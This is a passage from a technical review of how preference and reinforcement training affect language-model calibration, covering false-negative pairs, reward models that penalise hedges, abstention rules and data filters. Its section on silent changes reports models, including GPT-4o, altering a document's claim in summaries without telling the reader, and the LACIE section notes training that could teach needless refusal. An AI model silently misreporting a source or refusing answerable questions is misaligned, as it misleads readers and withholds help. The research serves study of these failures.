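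Their explanation is preference collapse, in which training turns a moderate preference into near-certainty. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

One of their baselines, temperature scaling, offers a partial check. It divides all of a model's logits by a single number, which makes its probabilities less extreme without changing which answer is most likely. It removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE on these questions. That is consistent with probabilities that have become uniformly too extreme, but other causes would have the same effect on the probabilities, and much of the error remained.

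Parikh and colleagues compared calibration between training stages by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on worked solutions and then training the result with DPO. In the single run they use as an illustration, the ECE was 18.10 after supervised fine-tuning and 19.45 after DPO, but their averages over five random splits are less consistent. The last column is for models trained on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, instead of on data from the same source as the evaluation data.

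| Test set | ECE after supervised tuning | ECE after DPO | Change in ECE | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE after training on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 21.68 | 19.41 | −2.27 | +2.50 | +0.77 |
| SNLI | 25.19 | 26.74 | +1.55 | +2.92 | −0.81 |
| ANLI | 24.66 | 24.72 | +0.06 | +0.88 | +5.87 |
| TLDR | 28.10 | 28.51 | +0.41 | +1.63 | +1.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.84 | 25.86 | +0.02 | +1.05 | +3.24 |

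DPO left the average ECE unchanged on familiar data and raised it by about two points on unfamiliar data. In both cases, most of the miscalibration was already there after supervised fine-tuning, so anyone who had measured only the final model would have blamed DPO for it.

Other comparisons found a much larger effect. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. When answers were grouped by meaning, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The ECE rose in all five, with the largest increase from 0.017 to 0.264, and the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 grew by a factor of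 10 to 35.

### Why the size of the effect differs

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different starting points. Huang, Li and colleagues started with base models, some of them almost perfectly calibrated, and measured the combined effect of all later training. Parikh and colleagues started with a fine-tuned model that was already poorly calibrated and measured the effect of DPO alone.

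Accuracy differs too. In Parikh and colleagues' table, DPO raised accuracy on every familiar test set, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. The five chat models in *The Alignment Paradox* were 8 to 11 points less accurate than their base models, which could account for a fifth to two fifths of the rise in ECE. Some of the drop might have come from grading, since a program graded answers by searching the text for the reference answer, although the paper reports that blind audits confirmed more than 98.6% of the hallucinations.

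The prompt format mattered more than the paper allows. Huang, Li and colleagues repeated the test with the chat models on the same plain prompts as the base models, and counted the wrong answers with high confidence:

| Model family | Base model | Chat model, chat format | Chat model, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

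They conclude that the changed weights account for the vast majority of the increase. By these counts, though, removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The measure may be partly responsible, because it is the geometric mean over the whole response, which rises if the chat format leads the model to surround its answer with predictable words.

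Grouping answers by meaning removes one source of false alarms, but the remaining increase is still large, and there is other evidence that the overconfidence is real. Huang, Li and colleagues took the questions that a chat model had got wrong with high confidence and sampled ten more answers to each. The model repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. The researchers also found that semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers fairly well in base models (AUC 0.78) but hardly better than chance in chat models (AUC 0.51).

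### Training on wrong answers only

*Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, ICLR 2025) found that preference training can lower the ECE even when the data contain no correct answers. The team trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on pairs in which both answers were wrong but one was closer to the truth. For instance, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is better than one of length 11. The table gives the average over eight versions of the data, which differed in who wrote the answers and how they were ranked.

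| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling blanks with entities | 0.555 | 0.587 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Writing biographies | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.576 | 0.521 |
| Finding shortest paths | 0.142 | 0.225 | 0.649 | 0.542 |

The ECE fell by 0.044 on average, with nearly all of the drop on the last two tasks. Yao and colleagues suggest that learning to tell bad answers from worse ones makes the model's confidence more reliable. A simpler explanation, which fits the two tasks equally well, is that the model was right more often while its confidence barely changed. With so few correct answers and so high an ECE, the model was almost certainly overconfident in every bin. If so, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, which puts mean confidence on biographies at 0.60 both before and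 after training, and on shortest paths at 0.79 before and 0.77 after.

The results also varied across the 32 combinations of task and data, with the ECE rising in nine of them. Each test set contained only about 40 to 60 questions. For comparison, Yao and colleagues also trained on conventional pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, with the right one preferred, using three of the tasks and two sources of answers. The ECE fell in four of those six cases. In one of the other two, on commonsense questions, it rose from 0.053 to 0.183.

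DPO therefore doesn't always damage calibration. The study doesn't test the effect of false negatives, since neither kind of pair rejects a correct answer. But it does give a reason to be careful when interpreting a lower ECE after training, because the model's answers may have improved without its confidence becoming a better guide to which ones are right.

### Four possible causes of overconfidence

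False negatives can directly cause overconfidence. Training against "Green" concentrates probability on "Red", and the model may then also concentrate probability on one answer to other questions, even when that answer is wrong. This spread to other questions is a conjecture.

Preference collapse is a broader explanation because pairs that aren't ties also contribute to it, including those whose rejected answer really is worse. Some of the collapse would therefore remain even if every false negative were removed.

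DPO's loss depends only on a ratio of probabilities and, as Parikh and colleagues emphasise, does not constrain their absolute size. Supervised fine-tuning instead minimises cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the stored answer. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on 60% of them, lowering its confidence on that group would reduce the cross-entropy, so supervised fine-tuning favours that change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its cross-entropy. DPO's loss does not correct confidence in this way, so confidence can drift even when the data is perfectly labelled.

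An experiment in *The Alignment Paradox* supports this third explanation. Huang, Li and colleagues limited how far DPO could push the margin, with a tighter limit where the model was uncertain. Over several passes through the data, the limit reduced confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO. Unlimited margins evidently contribute to the problem, but the experiment does not show whether the pairs that produced them were false negatives, ties or correctly labelled.

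The fourth cause is the reward used in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the standard reward in RLVR depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same reward of 0 as one given with 51%, so the reward doesn't train the model to be less confident in its wrong answers.

### Does overconfidence need false negatives?

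Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as they trained it on maths problems with GRPO. They tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, with eight samples per problem. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers. Overconfidence, measured as the ECE over only those bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, increased from 0.312 to 0.362. It grew less than confidence did, presumably because accuracy also improved.

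Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that this kind of training leads to overconfidence. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct responses, "Red" and "Green", earns the full reward. Their claim that any optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response is therefore too strong. However, spreading probability over several correct responses never raises the reward, so a drift towards one of them does not lower it.

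A model can put all its probability on a correct answer without being overconfident. It becomes overconfident when these high probabilities carry over to questions it gets wrong, and Ma and colleagues argue that this happens because similar inputs produce similar logits. Their argument assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes, so if the argument is right, reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence without any false negatives.

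Xie and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for DPO. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, but they report that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The rejected answers in their DPO data were wrong labels or empty strings, so few of them can have been correct.

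Overconfidence therefore seems able to arise without false negatives, but they could still add to it. The GRPO run used an ordinary verifier, which will have rejected some correct answers, and the effect of those rejections on the final 0.98 is unknown.

Experiments with noisy labels even suggest that false negatives might reduce confidence under a different loss. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, adapted a small language model that sorts bank customers' messages by choosing from ten options. As with a verifier, the model learned only whether the option chosen was right. Yuan then reversed a share of these marks, so that some correct choices counted as wrong and some wrong ones as correct:

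| Share of marks reversed | ECE |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.059 |
| 20% | 0.164 |
| 30% | 0.214 |

With 20% of the marks reversed, the model was about 91% accurate but 74% confident on average. The loss was the squared difference between the model's probability and the mark, which trains the model to predict how often a choice gets a good mark. At 91% accuracy, that happens in $0.91\times 0.8 + 0.09\times 0.2 \approx 75\%$ of cases, close to the model's average confidence. If only marks on correct choices had been reversed, at the same 20% rate, the figure would have been 73%, so false negatives alone should produce about the same underconfidence.

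*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* reports the same pattern for supervised training. Its classifier was 12 points underconfident when 20% of the labels were wrong and 24 points underconfident when 40% were wrong. Part of the underconfidence may come from a later calibration step that used the same faulty labels. Both studies also trained only one model at each noise level.

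When a loss rewards a model for matching observed frequencies, wrong labels make the model less confident. DPO instead rewards a model for widening the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, even when the rejected answer is correct. False negatives could therefore raise confidence under DPO while lowering it under a frequency-matching loss.

### The missing experiment

Two searches of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that varies only the share of false negatives and measures calibration. Lee and colleagues came close with four combinations of correct and incorrect maths answers, but they measured accuracy instead of calibration. Yuan's study measured calibration, but it had errors in both directions and a loss that developers rarely use for preference training.

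The missing experiment would work as follows:

1. Take one supervised model and 10,000 questions with several valid answers each. For every question, build a pair with a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one, and verify both.
2. For 4,000 of the questions, prepare three more correct answers: a paraphrase of the chosen one, a different valid answer, and a correct answer with a justified hedge. Match their length, and how likely the model finds them, to those of the incorrect answers they will replace.
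3. Replace the rejected answer with a correct one in 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the pairs, using one kind per run. The pairs altered at 10% should also be among those altered at 20% and 40%, as in Yuan's study, so that chance differences between questions don't blur the comparison.
4. As a control, train on the same data with the altered pairs dropped.
5. Repeat each run with five random seeds, save checkpoints along the way, and test all of them on 5,000 new questions with the procedure above.

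Three kinds of false negative at three non-zero rates, plus three controls and one clean set, make 13 versions of the data, or 65 training runs at five per version. With 5,000 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 0.65 points, so the test could detect a change of a few points, but a hundred or so questions would be too few.

Comparing a contaminated run with its control measures the gain from a perfect filter, while comparing it with the clean run measures the gain from replacing each false negative with a real negative. Since dropping pairs also shortens training, the researcher should compare checkpoints after the same number of updates as well as at the end.

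Suppose the supervised model is 3 points overconfident. After DPO, the clean run is 9 points overconfident, the control with 40% of the pairs dropped is also at 9, and the run with 40% false negatives is at 13. False negatives would account for four of the ten added points, and the other six would come from causes that no filter could remove. If the contaminated run were only 6 points overconfident instead, false negatives would be offsetting part of the overconfidence, and cleaning the data would make calibration worse.

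Two further versions would help to separate the causes. One presents every altered pair in both orders, so the model sees the same texts but neither answer consistently wins. If overconfidence drops to the control's level, the fixed order caused the excess. The other replaces the altered pairs with pairs of two wrong answers, as in Yao and colleagues' study. If this has the same effect as the false negatives, the effect comes from the two answers being equally right or wrong, and rejecting a correct one does no additional harm.

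For reinforcement learning, the researcher would make a reliable verifier reject 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of correct answers. These percentages are false-negative rates rather than the share of rejected answers that are correct, because that share changes as the model improves. In the control, the researcher would leave the wrongly rejected answers out of the group before computing the advantages.

These runs also need a comparison at equal accuracy. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of RLVR with unreliable verifiers, verifier errors slow training but don't change its eventual result, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A run with many false negatives could therefore look less overconfident than the clean run at step 500 because it has learned less by then.

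## Checking whether training punishes hedging and admissions of ignorance

Calibration tests show whether a model has become overconfident, but only after training. Before training starts, a developer can use a few hundred questions with known answers to check whether the reward model or judge marks answers down for admitting doubt.

### The hedge and abstention test

1. Collect the questions, each with a verified correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Have the model answer every question ten times before training, and record how often it is right.
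2. Write both answers plainly, then again with a hedge in front, and change nothing else. Use several different hedges. As a control, write a version with a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here is the answer to your question:".
3. Score every version with the reward model. If a judge compares answers in pairs, show it each pair in both orders, because judges often favour one position.
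4. Count how often the plain correct answer beats the plain wrong one, and how often the hedged correct answer does. The difference is the hedge penalty.
5. Repeat with an abstention. On questions the model almost never gets right, compare "I don't know" with the wrong answer. On questions it almost always gets right, compare "I don't know" with the correct answer.

Suppose the correct answer wins on 340 of 400 questions when stated plainly, 332 with the neutral opening and 260 with the hedge. The hedge penalty is 20 percentage points, and the extra words account for about two of those points. On at least 72 questions, the correct answer wins with the neutral opening and loses with the hedge.

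DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer has to look at the data or the trained model. In the data, the developer can look for pairs that rank an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. In the trained model, the growth factor $g$ shows whether training raised the probability of the unhedged wrong answer more than that of the hedged correct one.

### When the preference is a false negative

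In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) write that a good reward model should rank unhedged correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and unhedged wrong answers. If an unhedged wrong answer scores higher than a hedged correct one, the reward model has made an error, regardless of what the model being trained knows.

A preference for a plain correct answer over a hedged one is harder to judge. The preference is fair if the model nearly always gets the question right, because the hedge is then needless, but if the model is often wrong, the hedged answer is a false negative. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases because it scores a single answer without access to the model's other answers, so the first step of the test is to record the model's accuracy.

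The same reasoning applies to abstentions. The reward model should score "I don't know" above a wrong answer when the model being trained could not have answered reliably, and below the correct answer when it could have. If the reward model gets the second comparison wrong, it will train the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

### How five reward models scored hedges

Fein and colleagues ran the hedge test on five reward models, using four sets of questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table gives averages over the four question sets, before and after a correction the researchers developed.

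| Reward model | Hedged correct answer wins | Hedge penalty (points) | Wins after correction | Penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40.1% | 9.4 | 49.1% | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28.1% | 30.6 | 59.5% | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53.1% | 23.1 | 74.2% | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52.1% | 22.6 | 74.5% | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 45.7% | 27.1 | 72.2% | 0.8 |

One short hedge reduced even the best of these models to about 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

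The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version in 99.7% of cases where it could tell and 98.6% of cases where it couldn't. In one clear exception to the general pattern, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with especially plausible wrong answers.

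The correction removes hedging from what the reward model scores. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, $h$, and its last layer turns that list into a score. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge. The average difference between the hedged and plain lists, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

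$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The constant $\alpha$, normally 1, sets the strength of the correction. In an invented example, each answer has two numbers, the first for hedging and the second for correctness, and its score is the second minus the first. A plain correct answer (0, 2) scores 2, a hedged correct answer (3, 2) scores −1, and a plain wrong answer (0, 0) scores 0, so the wrong answer scores higher than the hedged correct one. After the correction sets the first number to 0, the scores are 2, 2 and 0.

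In the real models, the correction did more than make hedged and plain answers equal. Skywork-Llama-8B's remaining preference for plain answers depended on whether it could distinguish correct from incorrect ones. On MMLU, it preferred the plain correct answer in 65.4% of cases where it could and 33.7% of cases where it couldn't. Average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

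The right correction strength varies between models, though. In a related test, the reward models chose between the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence for each answer. A full-strength correction raised the correlation between the chosen label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it is unknown how much more honestly such a model would hedge.

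### Earlier evidence from reward scores and human ratings

The oldest of the five reward models, DeBERTa, had already penalized hedging in a simpler test. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Since the openings contained no answer, the scores reflect wording alone. DeBERTa's penalty in the newer test is the smallest of the five, probably because it picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedges, which left little accuracy to lose.

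Zhou and colleagues traced the bias to the preference data used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore disliked hedges without favouring emphasis. These differences are small, and the counts do not control for correctness, so some hedged answers may have been rejected because they were wrong. The test with matched versions of each answer avoids this problem.

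In a further experiment, readers took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so losing hedges matters even if a model never claims to be certain. Twenty-five people saw hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an AI system's answer, and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of both the emphatic and the plain openings, but only about 10% of the hedged ones.

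### Data without an "I don't know"

A data set discourages abstention if every reference answer is substantive, because an abstention can never match the reference. If preference pairs always use the reference as the chosen response, an abstention can appear only as the rejected one.

With a verifier and GRPO, training punishes an abstention whenever another attempt at the same question happens to succeed, and never rewards one. Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times, with one correct guess, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the abstentions get −0.38, the same as the wrong guesses. If no guess is correct, all eight rewards are equal, so the question has no effect.

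Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, found signs of this gap in models that can call tools, such as a weather service or a database. Every question in their test requires a tool, so a model that answers directly is in effect making the answer up. The model can also call a tool, ask for missing information, or say it is unable to answer. When the prompt offered no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call for 67% of the questions. The Qwen 2.5 models seldom chose "unable to answer" and instead answered directly or asked for more information. Ross and colleagues suggest the cause is that public training data contain few or no examples of a model admitting it cannot answer.

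They then added such examples to the training of their own models, in two ways. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model show both the benefit and the danger:

| Training | Correct tool call when a tool fits | No tool call when none fits | Tool call when there are no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling data | 62.2% | 36.3% | 19% |
| With When2Call examples, supervised | 57.5% | 61.0% | 7.0% |
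| With When2Call pairs, preference training | 62.5% | 78.1% | 1.2% |

Supervised training on the new examples made the model too cautious, and its score fell by almost five points on questions that a tool could answer. Preference training avoided this drop for the 8-billion-parameter model and reduced it from 6.2 to 3.9 points for a smaller one. The training method may not explain all of the improvement, because the preference data also contained a higher proportion of questions for which a tool call was correct.

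### Rules that reward abstention only where it is justified

In the When2Call preference data, "unable to answer" is the chosen response only when the available tools cannot answer the question. For other questions it can be the rejected response, but the chosen response is then always the correct tool call or the right follow-up question, never a made-up answer.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used a similar rule for questions about criminal law. Each question came with ten retrieved passages. In half the versions, one passage contained the answer, and in the other half the researchers had removed it. Four language models answered from the passages, and a judge labelled their responses. An abstention beat any attempt to answer when the evidence was missing and lost to any attempt when it was present. When the evidence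 was present, two attempts were ranked by whether they were faithful to the passages, correct and complete. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs out of 3,600 comparisons.

When the evidence is present, this rule ranks attempts above abstentions before it considers correctness. A response that invents a prison sentence therefore beats one that says the passages do not seem to state the sentence. If the answering model really had failed to find the passage, its abstention was honest, and the pair contains a false negative.

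The legal data also show how length can distort an abstention test. Abstentions are usually short, and responses are commonly scored by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens. At an average of −0.5 per token, ten tokens total −5 and sixty total −30, so the short abstention scores higher regardless of its content. Franzone and colleagues trained the model Ministral-8B to rank the responses. Its accuracy rose from 59.3% to only 61.9% with the original pairs, but to 81.8% after they rewrote responses to similar lengths. They tested only whether the model ranked responses correctly, so the answers it writes itself may not have improved as much.

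### Training with a listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, base the preference on how an answer comes across. A model gave ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second language model, the listener, read each response with the answer itself blanked out, and accepted or rejected it according to how confident it sounded. The researchers then ranked the responses in this order:

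1. correct and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. correct but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

The rule penalises a correct answer that the listener rejects, and ranks it below a wrong answer that the listener also rejects. This is a deliberate false negative if answers are judged on correctness alone, but the ranking is right if the aim is to match how confident an answer sounds to whether it is correct, because the correct answer should have sounded more confident.

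The rule's average effect depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on a question with probability $p$, however it words the answer, and the listener accepts confident responses and rejects hedged ones. When a confident response is compared with a hedged one, the confident response wins if both are correct, which has probability $p^2$. The hedged response wins if the confident one is wrong, which has probability $1-p$, and otherwise they tie. Hedging therefore wins more often when $p$ is below about 0.62. At $p = 0.3$, the hedged response wins 70% of comparisons and the confident one wins 9%. At $p = 0.9$, those figures are 10% and 81%. Individual pairs may punish a justified hedge, but across many pairs the model learns to hedge where it is often wrong.

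The method also worked with human listeners, who accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and accepted correct answers about as often as before. The model also began to say "I don't know" more often on questions it was likely to get wrong, although the rule has no category for abstentions.

The ranking could explain this. An abstention matches no reference answer, and the listener will normally reject it, so it falls in the top group. It then ranks above a hedged correct answer, and no response ranks above it, even on questions the model can answer. Training of this kind could therefore teach the model to refuse needlessly, and the acceptance rate for correct answers would not reveal the problem.

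| Rule | An abstention beats | An abstention loses to |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | nothing | correct answers |
| When2Call | any other response, if no tool can answer | the correct tool call or follow-up question |
| Legal reward models | any attempt, if the evidence is missing | any attempt, if the evidence is present |
| LACIE | confident wrong answers and hedged correct ones | nothing |

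When2Call has the safest rule of the four because it penalises needless abstention but never ranks an abstention below a wrong answer. But the rule works because the list of tools determines whether the question can be answered. For questions of fact, the developer has to sample the model's answers, as in the first step of the test, to find out what that model knows.

### Silent changes to sensitive text

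A model that disagrees with a text can summarise it accurately and add a disclaimer. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that models often change the text's claim instead, without telling the reader. In one case, the prompt told GPT-4o to report only the document's content. The document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, but GPT-4o wrote in its summary that experts had refuted this.

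The researchers call this alignment-induced unfaithfulness. They measured it with 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim, which agrees with the model's knowledge in one version and contradicts it in the other. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The gap is the share of faithful summaries for the agreeing versions minus the share for the contradicting ones. For four models, the researchers could test the version saved after each training stage:

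| Model | Gap after supervised tuning (points) | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap grew most at the DPO stage in all four. In Tulu 3 70B, summaries silently reversed the claims of 2.8% of contradicting documents before DPO and 23.9% after. Hedging stayed level in Zahraei and colleagues' own counts, at 3.5% before and 3.6% after, which doesn't support their claim that DPO trains away the hedges that would have made the change visible.

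False negatives could explain part of this. Zahraei and colleagues propose that faithful summaries of harmful claims were labelled as rejected in the DPO data because repeating the claims seemed harmful. Those summaries would be false negatives if judged on accuracy. However, the researchers did not count such pairs, and their experiments only partly support the idea.

One experiment retrained an 8-billion-parameter model after filtering safety-related examples out of the training data. After DPO, the gap on sensitive documents was 32.9 points instead of 40.4. Most of the gap remained, so mislabelled safety pairs are unlikely to be its main cause unless the filter missed many of them.

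In another experiment, the researchers ran DPO on the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, using 1,119 new pairs in which a faithful summary was always preferred to an unfaithful one. The resulting gap was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points that the original DPO model showed with the same prompt. But the supervised version had started with a gap of about 6 points, measured with a slightly different prompt. The new pairs may have done nothing to improve faithfulness, and the gap may be smaller than the original DPO model's because the original pairs were left out. That would still suggest that the original preference data, or the way DPO used them, contributed to the larger gap. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

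Likelihood displacement could also explain the gap, even if no pairs are mislabelled. A faithful summary and its reversal share most of their words, and DPO on similar responses can shift probability to the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Tulu 3's preference data are public, so a researcher could test the two explanations. They could count the pairs in which the rejected response reports a source accurately and the chosen one alters it, then train without those pairs. If that removed most of the gap, false negatives would be the better explanation.

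## Filtering the pairs before training

The most direct remedy for a false negative is to delete the pair before training. Five filters can find such pairs, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work, so that the more demanding ones have fewer pairs to check.

1. Compare the rejected answer with the reference answer, and drop the pair if the two are equivalent. A program can often do this.
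2. Drop ties, meaning pairs whose two answers get nearly the same score from a reward model or judge.
3. Ask a judge to name a specific defect in the rejected answer, such as a wrong date, and drop the pair if it finds none.
4. Ask several judges to compare the answers, and keep the pair only if nearly all of them prefer the chosen one.
5. Start training, and drop the pairs whose margin stays negative.

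In principle, they should catch the following:

| Filter | Paraphrase | Different valid answer | Correct answer with a hedge | Justified abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | most | none, unless the reference lists them | most, if it compares only final answers | none |
| Ties | most | many | few, if the scorer penalises hedges | few |
| Stated defect | most | many, if the judge can check facts | most, if doubt does not count as a defect | only with a record of what the model knows |
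| Agreement | most | most | few, if the judges share a dislike of hedges | few |
| Negative margin | some | some | some | some |

The equivalence filter deletes every pair whose answers differ only in how confident they sound. This has a side effect on honesty training, because it removes pairs in which a hedged guess is rightly preferred to a bold one. A developer who uses such pairs to train stated confidence has to exempt them from the filter.

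### Rejected answers that match the reference

Simple checks can remove a large part of a data set. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) started from 3,000 public reasoning pairs and kept 1,659 after removing repeated questions and pairs with identical final answers. To generate new rejected answers, the researchers ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions and discarded every response that reached the correct result. This left 2,475, so about half of the new negatives would have been false without the check.

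*TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to tool calls on a much larger scale. The chosen response is a call from a successful conversation, and the rejected one comes from one of six small models, picked because small models make many mistakes. Even so, 29% of the rejected calls were indistinguishable from the reference.

| Step | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,648,704 |
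| Rejected call indistinguishable from the reference | −2,795,897 |
| Reference contains a text value of more than 30 words | −1,652,192 |
| Rejected call matches a later reference call | −81,318 |
| Removed by these three rules together | −4,471,340 |
| Duplicates | −661,861 |
| Kept | 4,515,503 |

Some pairs broke more than one rule, so the three counts add up to slightly more than the number of pairs that broke at least one rule. The second rule exists because a program cannot reliably judge whether two long texts mean the same thing. The third removes calls that were right but came too early in the conversation.

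The comparison measures agreement with the reference, and Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining rejected calls may be valid alternatives. In one pair they kept, the calls for the price of Bitcoin are identical except that the chosen one has "usd" and the rejected one has "USD". Only running the rejected call would show whether it fails because the service is case-sensitive or works and is therefore a false negative.

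The data also contain no requests for which every tool is unsuitable, a fault that checking individual pairs cannot reveal. Any response without a tool call is therefore a rejected one. After training on four separate samples of the data, a 3-billion-parameter model recognised 65.8% to 69.2% of the requests that no tool fits, down from 76.0% before training. Training on another tool-calling data set left this figure at 75.0% to 77.9%. The model learned to abstain less even though each rejected refusal may have been a true negative. The remedy is to add requests where abstaining is right, as When2Call does.

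### Requiring a stated defect

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to read two accounts of an event and extract the statements that agree, that conflict, or that appear in only one. The reference extraction is the chosen response, and the rejected one usually comes from a weak 1-billion-parameter model. They accept a prediction as the rejected response only if it omits correct items, adds wrong ones, or replaces correct items with wrong ones. They exclude correct predictions and empty outputs.

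For omissions and additions, the number of items may differ from the reference by at most a quarter, or by one if the list is short. Replacements keep the length the same and are the most common negatives, so the model cannot learn to tell good from bad by length. If the weak model made no suitable error, a program creates one. For a conflict, for example, it can insert two statements that agree, taken from the same accounts. If this also fails, the example is dropped.

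A stated defect can be wrong if the reference used to identify it is incomplete. A person who searched 100 pairs of accounts found 182 conflicts, 14 of which were missing from the automatic references. If the weak model finds one of those 14, the comparison counts it as a wrong addition, even though the conflict is real. Additions are meant to supply 40% of the negatives for conflicts.

On conflicts, DPO lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrong items) of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22.7 to 18.6, while supervised fine-tuning on the same references raised it to 50.8. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that pairs differing in only a few items give a weak signal. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, because such pairs share most of their text. No run used unfiltered negatives, so the filter's effect is unknown.

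Defects are easiest to establish when the answer is yes or no. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether an action on a phone screen had worked. They sampled five responses per action and paired verdicts that matched a human-checked label with verdicts that contradicted it. They left out actions whose label was still in dispute and actions for which the model had not given both a right and a wrong verdict. The 880 actions yielded 559 pairs. Each action has only one correct verdict, but a rejected response may still contain sound reasoning before its wrong verdict, because Guo and colleagues selected responses by verdict alone.

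### Changing the instruction instead of dropping the pair

Some rejected responses are better than the chosen one in one respect and worse in another. Suppose an instruction has six constraints, A to F. The chosen response meets A, B, C and D, and the rejected one meets D, E and F. The chosen response is preferred because it meets more constraints, but the pair also trains the model against meeting E and F. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, found that the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint in only 63% of pairs built directly from sampled responses.

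Their method rewrites the instruction. It replaces each constraint that the chosen response fails with its opposite, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". Once E and F are reversed, the chosen response meets all six constraints and the rejected one meets only D. The gap grows from one constraint to five. The loss also requires a larger margin for a larger gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m - \gamma g)$$

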